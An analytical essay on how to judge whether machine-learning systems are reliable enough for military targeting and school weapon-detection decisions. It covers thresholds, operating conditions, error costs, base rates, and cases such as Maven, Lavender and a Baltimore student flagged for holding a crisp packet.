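# Judging whether machine learning is reliable enough for use-of-force decisions

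## What the systems do and what trusting them means

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect data, such as labeled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the software until its output fits the labels. Armed forces use such software to find, classify and rank possible targets, and some police forces and schools use it to look for guns. The output feeds into use-of-force decisions, which are decisions to attack, to shoot, or to threaten or restrain someone by force, including the steps that identify the target. Whether the software is good enough for this use depends first on its reliability, which is the probability that it does a stated task correctly under stated conditions with stated users.

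Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by Palantir, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. These figures don't measure how often US forces struck what they intended to strike.

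### From image to strike

Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher driving among civilian lorries. The first step is detection, in which a computer-vision model, a program fitted to images by machine learning, searches each frame and puts a box around whatever resembles an object of interest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven's models learned from millions of labelled images, and the screen shows yellow boxes for potential targets and blue ones for friendly forces and no-strike zones.

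Classification attaches a label to the box: launcher, lorry, bus. One network often does both detection and classification, but either can fail separately, since a model may miss the launcher or find it and label it a fuel tanker. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a vehicle that goes under a bridge is treated as the same vehicle when it comes out. A tracking error can move a correct label onto the wrong lorry. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US intelligence agency that has produced vision models for Maven, lists among its successes models that meet or exceed human performance at detection, classification and tracking. That claim means little without details of the objects, sensors and weather involved, and of the humans used for comparison.

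After tracking come ranking and recommendation. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, by time to strike, distance and fuel. Much of this could be ordinary arithmetic with no learning in it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also have a place here: they look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. (Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 turned partly on autonomous weapons, supplied Maven's.)

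The last step is engagement. In Maven the user orders the strike and watches its effects on the same screen. A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a promise from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise covers the end of the sequence, but machine learning enters at the beginning. If the detector misses a launcher, no box appears and the user has nothing to decide. If the classifier labels a bus as a launcher, the user sees the bus as a candidate target with a list of weapons beside it. Analysts can review and correct the labels, and CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without making it less rigorous. Its most striking evidence is an exercise in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq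 war. This is evidence of output per person, but supporting the claim about rigour would require a count of errors.

### Scores and thresholds

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high contains 120,000 of them, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A classifier is a formula that takes in all these numbers and returns a single number, the score, usually between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable values called parameters, often millions of them, which are more or less random at the start of training.

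The parameters are set by training. People label a large collection of images, 1 for "launcher" and 0 for "no launcher". The training algorithm runs an image through the formula, compares the score with the label, and adjusts every parameter slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then freeze the parameters, and the classifier will return a score for any image, including images unlike any in the collection. A drone that uses a trained network stores the parameters, not the training images. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman is therefore slightly inaccurate about such networks when he describes a drone's software, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, as comparing camera images with examples uploaded earlier.

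To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, *t*. The system marks an object as a target when its score is *t* or higher. It can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is marking a person or object as a target or threat when it is not one, and a miss is failing to mark a real one. The invented figures below show how raising the threshold affects the results of a classifier that examines 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles.

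| Threshold | Launchers marked | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 12 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 5 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the system finds nearly every launcher, but about two thirds of its 277 boxes are around something else. At 0.9, nearly every box is right, but the system misses 40 launchers. No threshold removes both errors, because some lorries score higher than some launchers. A better classifier or a sharper camera can reduce both, but moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. The training data do not show how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

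The same arithmetic applies to systems that don't use images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that gives people risk scores based on phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The arithmetic also applies to the weapon detectors used by police and schools, in which software analyses a camera feed and sends an alert when the score for "gun" passes the threshold. A false alarm may send armed officers towards a teenager holding an umbrella, and a miss may leave a gunman unnoticed. The stakes and the law differ from those of war, but the question is still whether anyone should act on the alert.

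### Who selects the target

Maven, Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person makes the decision. Gospel is Lavender's counterpart for buildings and infrastructure. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes that definition as the standard view among states, the Red Cross and many campaigners.

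Autonomous weapons in this sense have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, has been in service since the 1990s and can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes. The American LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, can pick out a particular vessel from a group. Autonomy also does not require machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard definition covers purely mechanical devices, even landmines. They consider this breadth a weakness, but narrower definitions have problems too. Britain's defence ministry used to call a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

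Some drones used in the war in Ukraine are near the border between human and machine control. Many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The pilot marks a target, and software follows it through the last seconds of flight if Russian jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator quoted in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, says that humans still have a significant role in every system now deployed, above all in choosing the target. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control.

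Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone to the station and its software then selected the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. Whether people or software chose the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks. The evidence is also indirect, since investigators inferred the drone's behaviour from a computer and software in the wreckage. A test in Sweden in January 2026 is less ambiguous. People set the limits of the mission and started it, and the drone then found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, while a pilot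 stood by and did not intervene.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters less for judging reliability than public debate might suggest. The same vision model could sit in a drone or behind an analyst's screen and make the same mistakes in both, but the rest of the system differs. Wood and colleagues argue that concerns about an autonomous weapon with a narrow task are mostly about reliability, predictability and the likelihood of mistaken targets. A decision-support system adds a person, who may catch the software's errors or may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. There is therefore more to test in decision support, including how the person responds to the software, and it is a mistake to treat it as the safe category that needs less testing.

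### Rules that nobody wrote

Engineers have assured software in weapons for decades, but learned software is harder to assure because its behaviour is not written as rules that a reviewer can read. Given a programmed rule such as "do not release the weapon below 500 metres", a reviewer can ask whether 500 is the right number and check what happens at 499. A reviewer can also see all of the launcher classifier's parameters, but none of them is a description of a launcher. If most of the launchers in the training images stood under camouflage netting, the classifier may have learned to respond to the netting. It would then score very well on test images with the same netting, and reading the code would not reveal the problem.

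Written rules cannot simply replace machine learning here. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) contrasts symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and offers precision and explanation, with approaches such as neural networks, which can recognise patterns where the rules are unclear or the evidence is incomplete. Nobody knows how to write a rule, in terms of pixels, that distinguishes a launcher from a lorry at dusk. Militaries use learned classifiers because they lack such a rule, so reviewers have no written rule to check.

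That leaves the training data and the observed behaviour as evidence. Data can be hard to interpret. The maker of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is a little over nine hours of footage at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people in them. Their conversion usefully puts the large number in perspective, but hours of footage are also the wrong measure, because 800,000 well-chosen stills of different vehicles in different weather could teach the algorithm far more than the same number taken in one afternoon on one test range.

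Engineers use three terms for the work of collecting such evidence. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation is checking whether it also does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Test and evaluation is the wider activity of collecting evidence of how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. If the specification requires the classifier to mark 95 per cent of the launchers in a certain set of images, testers can verify this by counting the launchers it marks. During validation, they might find that the set contained no launchers under trees, where the enemy parks them. Validation matters more for learned systems because a set of examples replaces much of the written specification. All of this assumes that the system in the field is the one the testers examined. Lundgren and Wood hold that a weapon that kept learning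 during use, and so could alter its own program, almost certainly could not pass the testing required for permissible fielding.

### Trust and what would warrant it

After a system has been tested, someone still has to decide whether to act on its output, and researchers discuss this decision in terms of trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may rely on it under a heavy workload despite doubts. Lee and See treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and equate it with what the system can actually do.

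People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call the first error overtrust and the second distrust. They add that good trust is specific to particular functions and changes with the circumstances. An analyst might have reason to accept Maven's labels for tanks in open desert but not for vans in a city.

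*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that trust can match the quality of a system and still be unwarranted. On its account, trust is warranted only if it results from trustworthiness, so that changing how trustworthy the system is could change how far people trust it. For example, an officer might trust an excellent detector because its display looks professional. The detector will work well, but the officer would have trusted a bad detector with the same display just as much. This account seems right, and it explains why evidence matters so much, because evidence connects the officer's attitude to the facts about the detector. For practical purposes, warranted trust is just reliance that the evidence about the system justifies.

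Some critics would drop the word "trust" altogether because, they argue, it implies a belief in the other party's good will, and a machine has no will. Balis and O'Neill report this objection and reply that they use "trust" for expectations about performance, with no assumption about motives. That is an adequate answer to the objection about the word. Roff and Danks (2018) raise a more serious challenge in *Trust but Verify*. They doubt that expectations about performance could ever be enough for an autonomous weapon. Soldiers trust a rifle because it is predictable. They trust one another in a deeper way, because they understand each other's values, beliefs and dispositions, and so can rely on each other in situations that no training covered. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for the first kind of trust.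 They also argue that the military's present ways of buying weapons and training with them give soldiers no way to develop the second.

Roff and Danks's slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* make clear that their argument is about machines that respond to shifts in context and construct their own plans, which they thought probably lay in the near future. Harpy is not such a machine, and neither is a classifier that puts boxes around lorries. For systems with a narrow task, testers can measure predictability within stated limits, and the argument gives no reason to think the measurement must fail. The argument has more force against a weapon with a broad goal and freedom in how to pursue it, but even there Roff and Danks do not conclude that trust is impossible. They suggest specialist handlers like those who work with military dogs, training alongside the whole unit, and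 a new process for developing and buying such weapons, and they suspect that all three may be necessary. Each suggestion is meant to give soldiers grounds for trust that they now lack. A commander would still have to decide what evidence would justify relying on the system, and for which use, as would an analyst using Maven or a head teacher with a gun detector.

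## Defining the task, the operating conditions and the errors that matter

The claim that a detector is "97 per cent reliable" can't be tested until somebody specifies the task, the conditions and the user. The figure might come from clear days over a desert range, with the manufacturer's engineers operating the detector. It might count the launchers the detector found but ignore the lorries it mistook for launchers.

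### Reliable for what, and for whom

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military technology, defends this view in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. Wood responds to critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish combatants from civilians reliably enough to be permissible. Wood argues that these critics treat reliability as a single number, which even a rifle doesn't have. Even if reliability means only how seldom a rifle jams, it depends on the environment. The rifle may jam least in a temperate forest, more in a tropical one, more still in a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. It also depends on the user, since a trained marine regularly clears sand from the breech and a novice may not. Wood would therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user.

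Suppose a rifle jams once per 1,000 rounds in the forest and 20 times per 1,000 in the desert. A test that fires half its rounds in each place would average 10.5 jams per 1,000, which is wrong for both places. Any overall score averages over some mixture of conditions, so it applies to a unit in the field only if that unit meets the same mixture.

Wood's second example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar stations and jammers. It generally locks on to the strongest radio source within its field of view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a crew fires it where the strongest source is a civilian transmitter, it will hit that transmitter. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place. The missile reliably hits the strongest transmitter in view, so it is reliable against enemy radars only where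 no civilian transmitter is stronger.

To account for context, testers should measure many probabilities, each tied to stated conditions. Wood writes that everything is contextual and user-dependent, and that laboratory tests cannot establish what a crew's skill contributes in the field. Taken literally, this would rule out testing, because no battle exactly repeats a test. But Wood's own examples depend on measurement. Marines know to clear the sand because people have seen rifles jam in it, and users can respect a weapon's limits only if somebody has found them. Testers can recruit soldiers who have taken the standard course rather than use the maker's experts. They can also compare crews who have the new weapon with crews who have the old one, which Wood considers fairer than comparing a machine with a person.

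This requires a lot more testing. Five terrains, four kinds of weather, three ranges and two levels of training make 120 combinations. Each needs its own trials or a good reason to think that results from a similar combination apply to it.

The missile example is less helpful for machine learning. A crew can avoid misusing the missile because it follows a rule that fits into one sentence. A learned classifier has no such rule, so its users cannot predict its errors until testing exposes them. Combat dogs are also opaque and can still be highly reliable, as Wood points out, but handlers know this from long observation of the dog, which is a form of testing. Users can fairly be blamed for predictable misbehaviour only if they had some way to predict it.

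### Writing the operating conditions

Makers of driverless cars write down an "operational design domain", which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes as the boundaries within which the system must work properly, such as geography, time of day and types of road. The equivalent for weapons is a statement of operating conditions, which lists the places, weather, sensors, targets, time limits and users for which the maker claims that the system works. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends that military testers adopt the carmakers' method and set the boundaries of the mission before running any test. This makes sense if, as GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) maintains, AI in weapons will have many of the reliability problems of driverless cars, including hidden ways of failing.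 One difference is that an enemy will deliberately exploit a weapon's weaknesses, for example by parking under trees after learning that a detector fails there.

Testers must be able to reproduce each condition, and users must be able to check it. The table gives an invented example for the launcher detector.

| Condition | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | Military vehicles | Two named types of launcher, moving or parked, without netting |
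| Terrain | Open country | Farmland and steppe with under 10% tree cover |
| Weather and light | Good visibility | Daylight, no rain or snow, visibility above 5 km |
| Sensor | Drone camera | One named camera, with the launcher at least 40 pixels long |
| Range | Normal range | 500 to 2,000 metres |
| Duration | One mission | Up to 60 minutes |
| Area | The front | A marked square, 20 km on each side |
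| User | Trained analyst | Analyst who has passed the standard course |

The maker can then claim that, within these conditions, the detector marks at least 95 per cent of launchers and at most 1 per cent of other vehicles, a claim that a tester could disprove.

Duration and area belong on the list because errors accumulate. Suppose the detector falsely marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and sees 50 of them an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, in the first hour. After four hours and 200 vehicles, it is about 87 per cent. The risk from a weapon that attacks whatever it marks may therefore be tolerable over ten minutes but not over four hours.

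No list of operating conditions covers everything, so whoever writes one must decide how to treat the conditions it omits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a car industry standard that offers two modes. The restrictive mode excludes any condition that isn't listed, and the permissive mode includes it. If nobody thought about snow, the permissive mode extends the maker's claim to snow even though the system was never tested in it. Weapons should have restrictive lists for that reason, even though commanders will sometimes have to forgo a useful system.

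The list must also state what the system should do outside the listed conditions. A driverless car that can no longer meet its requirements must switch to a fallback or bring itself into a "minimal risk condition", as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) explains. It might, for example, stop at the roadside. A launcher detector could withhold its boxes and warn the analyst, and a circling munition could disarm itself and land at a preset spot. But inaction can also be dangerous, since a ship's missile defence that switches itself off in heavy rain leaves the crew exposed. Testers have to deliberately take the system outside its conditions and check whether it does what the list requires.

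A written limit, such as an advertised detection range, helps testers tell a limitation from a failure. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* records a 2022 field test of Omnilert, an American product that searches school camera footage for guns. A school district's staff got no detections from one car-park camera. They could excuse the miss of an officer holding a rifle far away, where the image had only about 20 pixels per foot, but not the miss of a second officer, who held up a weapon well within the advertised range.

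In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's gun detection system was running. The company told Undark that no camera running the software had the gun in view (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). A school district spokesperson said that the system would not work "in every spot" (quoted in Futurism, *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*). A survivor is suing Omnilert, alleging that it knew, or should have known, about limits of camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility (NDTV, *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*). No court has ruled on these claims. The alleged limits resemble a list of operating conditions, which a school needs before it decides whether to keep its metal detectors. A maker that sets out the conditions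 only after a miss can explain away any miss.

Some tasks are much easier to bound than others. One of the easier cases is a weapon that attacks warships in an area of sea that a navy has checked for other traffic. The background is fairly uniform, there are few types of ship, and almost anything large that the weapon finds is a target. Testers can list the ship types and sea states and test the weapon against them. The navy still has to make sure that the area stays clear of other traffic. Wood suggests a comparable case on land, a system that clears an enemy trench and can operate only in that trench for a short time.

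A weapon that attacks armed people in a city may encounter soldiers, police officers and shop guards who all carry rifles. Which of them is a lawful target depends on roles and intentions that a camera may not capture. Omnilert leaves such distinctions to people, and its examples include starter pistols, toy guns, cadet drills and ceremonial firearms. A sharper image would not solve the problem, because the testers might not know the right label for a photograph. They can test whether a model marks every visible rifle in a city, but perhaps not whether it marks every enemy fighter, so one approval cannot cover both use at sea and use in a city. A former chief AI officer of the US agency NGA makes a similar case in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, which calls for the Pentagon to accredit models for specific uses instead of issuing blanket approvals.

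### Errors that differ in cost

The categories "false alarm" and "miss" are too coarse for judging a weapon. Marking a civilian as a target is a false alarm that may kill someone the law of war protects. Marking one's own forces as a target is also a false alarm, but the remedies differ because an army can fit transponders to its own vehicles but not to every civilian lorry. The Cipher Brief's example of a weapon hitting its own side is a torpedo in the film *The Hunt for Red October*. A submarine crew fires it with the safety features switched off, and it homes in on the nearest large source of sound, which is their own submarine.

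A detector may correctly identify a surrendering person as an enemy soldier with a rifle but wrongly mark that person as a target. If the test images are labeled only "soldier" or "civilian", this error counts as a success. Testers will discover it only if they include people who are surrendering or wounded and label them as non-targets.

Missing a real threat can also do harm, and critics of these weapons sometimes give this too little weight. A launcher that the detector misses may fire on a town, though the miss matters less if something else would have found the launcher. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the detector is used. An analyst may dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds, but in an autonomous weapon the same error may kill someone.

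It is possible to write these costs down as numbers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, does so in a test that asks AI models whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. Its formula is:

cost = *C*(miss) × *P*(event) × *P*(miss) + *C*(false alarm) × (1 − *P*(event)) × *P*(false alarm)

Each *C* is the weight given to one error. *P*(event) is the share of cases with a real event, *P*(miss) is the share of real events that the model misses, and *P*(false alarm) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. NIST sets the weight of a miss at 1, the weight of a false alarm at 20 and the share of real events at 1 per cent. It then divides the result by the lower of the scores for two trivial policies, flagging everything and flagging nothing. With these numbers, flagging nothing has the lower score, and the final score simplifies to *P*(miss) + 1,980 × *P*(false alarm). Lower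 is better, and a model that never flags anything scores 1.

A detector that misses 5 per cent of events and flags 1 per cent of harmless cases scores 19.85, so by this measure it is about twenty times worse than no detector. If the two costs are swapped, so that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1, the same detector scores about 0.10 and looks excellent. NIST's weighting is surprising, because NIST describes the cost of a false alarm as the time a dispatcher spends reviewing images, but readers can see the weighting and disagree with it. A maker that advertises "high accuracy" has usually also chosen a weighting, but hasn't disclosed it.

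Another drawback of using a weighted sum for weapons is that a detector can mark more civilians and still pass if it misses fewer launchers. Anyone who rejects that trade-off can set a separate limit for each kind of error and require the system to meet all of them.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

The base rate is the share of real targets or threats among everything the system examines. It depends on where the system is used, not on the detector, and it strongly affects how much a user should trust a flag.

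Suppose a district has 10,000 vehicles on its roads, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the military vehicles and falsely flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones will flag 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. Of its 194 flags, 49 per cent are correct. An analyst who strikes on every flag will hit slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones.

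In a district where 20 per cent of the vehicles are military, the same detector flags 1,900 of the 2,000 military vehicles and 80 of the 8,000 civilian ones, so 1,900 of its 1,980 flags, or 96 per cent, are correct.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *b* the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the detector flags, and *f* the share of non-targets that it flags. There are *Nb* real targets, which produce *Nbs* correct flags. There are *N*(1 − *b*) non-targets, which produce *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false flags. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels the *N*:

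share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The formula can also be solved for *f*. If a commander wants 95 per cent of flags to be right at a base rate of 1 per cent, *f* must be about 0.05 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000. That is one-twentieth of the rate for the detector in the example. Finding the 5 per cent of military vehicles that detector misses would raise the share of correct flags only from 49 to 50 per cent.

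Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector gets right, hides the problem. In the first district the detector classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 99 per cent, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 9,900 right.

The formula assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same from one district to the next, but they may differ if the second district has different lorries or more trees. The base rate can also change during a campaign. As an army destroys military vehicles, or their crews hide them, the military share of road traffic falls, so a flag that was credible in the first week may not be credible in the fourth.

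### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

Guns are far rarer in schools than military vehicles are in a war zone. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun in footage from a school camera, with a stated probability of 90 per cent, according to the lawsuit that Matthews (2026) summarises in *What is Omnilalert?*. A reviewer at the company looked at the image and passed it on.

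The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the alert went out at 7.04 pm to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police. Within two minutes two school safety officials and a police sergeant had reviewed and cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) stated that other staff received such alerts only "for awareness purposes". But at 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23. According to the lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards Allen and three friends, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

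The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the state's inspector general for education reported that the principal had not noticed it, and that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user overlook the message. The inspector general also found that the hand's position and angle, more than the bag, had triggered the flag.

Omnilert first responded that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). A company spokesperson told The Banner that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who had seen the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the episode "should not have happened" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). It added that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to people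 for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

Whether the software failed depends on its task. If the task was to send a reviewer anything that might be a gun, the flag was arguably a success, and "functioned as intended" refers only to that task. But The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that Omnilert has also claimed its system distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and other harmless objects, and by that standard the flag was an error. The officers who drew their guns needed to know whether the boy was armed, which is a different question from either of these.

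In the county, a forwarded alert by itself seems to have been weak evidence that police were needed. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the software's initial flags. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 initial flags would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. The lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of alerts as false positives. Matthews objects that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. That is a fair point about the alerts' usefulness, but an alert triggered by a replica is still a false alarm for the decision to send armed officers.

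Definitions matter just as much in Charles County, Maryland, which uses the same product. Its head of school security told The Banner that there had been no false positives in the district, but in the same interview described contacting parents when flagged pupils had been playing with toy weapons. Charles County does, however, send alerts only to its security team, which may well prevent episodes like the one at Kenwood.

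Published false-alarm rates for other detectors are scarce and hard to compare. Campus Safety Magazine's *How Advanced AI-Powered Gun Detection Improves Campus Safety* reports that some systems have false positives in "only 0.005 percent of alerts", which it equates to one person in 2,000. But one in 2,000 is 0.05 per cent, ten times as much, and the article has switched from a share of alerts to a share of people. Even at one person in 2,000, a school whose 2,000 pupils each pass a camera once a day would average one false alarm a day. ZeroEyes, a competitor, has published little about its accuracy, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Its system and human reviewers mistook the clarinet for a gun.

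New York's police released clearer numbers from a trial of a different technology, the walk-through scanners made by Evolv. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that officers made 2,749 scans at 20 subway stations in 30 days and recorded 118 false positives (4.29 per cent of scans). The scanners also found 12 knives, though the police would not say whether these were illegal. If every knife counts as a correct alert, about 9 per cent of the alerts were right. The scanners found no guns, but nobody knows whether any passenger carried one past them, so the trial doesn't show how often they miss a gun.

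## Choosing the standard of reliability

Suppose testers have stated a launcher detector's task and operating conditions, and have found that it identifies 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers. A commander still needs a standard for deciding whether to use it. Some people would compare the detector with a human, and others would apply the law of war or a fixed numerical limit. Still others hold that for some tasks no error rate is low enough.

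### Better than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known defence of the human standard in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin argues that robots only have to behave better than soldiers in battle, not perfectly, for fewer civilians to die, and gives six reasons why they could. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Its sensors may be better than human eyes, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress discard whatever contradicts their beliefs. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine more information in less time. Finally, a robot working among soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter them.

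For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies largely on a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

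These figures are a good reason not to assume that human decisions are humane, but they are not error rates for finding targets. The 10 per cent is a share of people, not of decisions, and kicking a civilian is a different failing from mistaking a lorry for a launcher. Some later works also cite the survey loosely. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, reports that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade who hurt or killed an innocent person. In the survey, these were the shares who "did not agree" that they would report it, which may include people who were undecided.

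An autonomous weapon should also be compared with the human it would replace. Arkin compares it with a soldier who is frightened, angry and in danger, but the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a pilot who watches a video feed from a safe room. That pilot has no need to shoot first either, and can use the same sensors. So at least two of Arkin's six advantages come from removing people from the vehicle rather than from the decision. Arkin acknowledges that distance has its own dangers, because people who kill from far away can more easily forget that they are killing.

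A fair test would give trained crews and the machine the same footage and the same amount of time, and count both missed launchers and false alarms. Some of the crews should be tired or under pressure, if that is how they would work in the field. Suppose the crews mark 90 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. A detector that marks more of the launchers and fewer of the civilian vehicles does better on both counts. If it marks more of both, nobody can call it "better than a human" without first deciding how many missed launchers one false alarm is worth.

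Even equal error rates would not mean equal risk. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. On average, ten will do so. If their errors are independent, the number will usually lie between 4 and 16. But if all 1,000 carry the same classifier and meet the same unfamiliar model of lorry, they may fail together. In the extreme case there is a 99 per cent chance of no errors and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is still ten. In general, the standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of how far it tends to stray from the average, is

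√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

where *n* is the number of weapons, *p* is the chance that each one errs, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. With 1,000 weapons and a 1 per cent error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 if the errors are independent and about 32 if *r* is only 0.1.

Soldiers' errors are correlated too. A whole unit may receive the same bad briefing, and in the 2006 survey the loss of a team member was associated with more ethical violations. But soldiers differ from one another, and one of them may question an order that the rest accept. Identical copies of a classifier lack this variety, although engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once. An army that uses the human standard should therefore limit errors on the worst plausible day as well as the average error rate.

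The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. The campaign group Article 36 objects that AI targeting has so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation, and argues that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh actual patterns of harm. Suppose a staff working by hand chooses 20 targets a day and gets 10 per cent wrong, making two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 200, the same staff makes ten mistakes a day. A lower error rate therefore does not establish that civilians are safer, and whether the extra strikes are worth it depends on what they achieve.

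None of this refutes Arkin's claim, which was mostly about machines that did not yet exist. Arkin admitted that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed, and listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. Arkin's later article, *Counterpoint*, calls the existing level of civilian casualties utterly unacceptable but suggests only limited uses for lethal autonomous weapons, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and high-intensity war between states. In such narrow tasks, testers can at least compare a machine with a soldier doing the same job.

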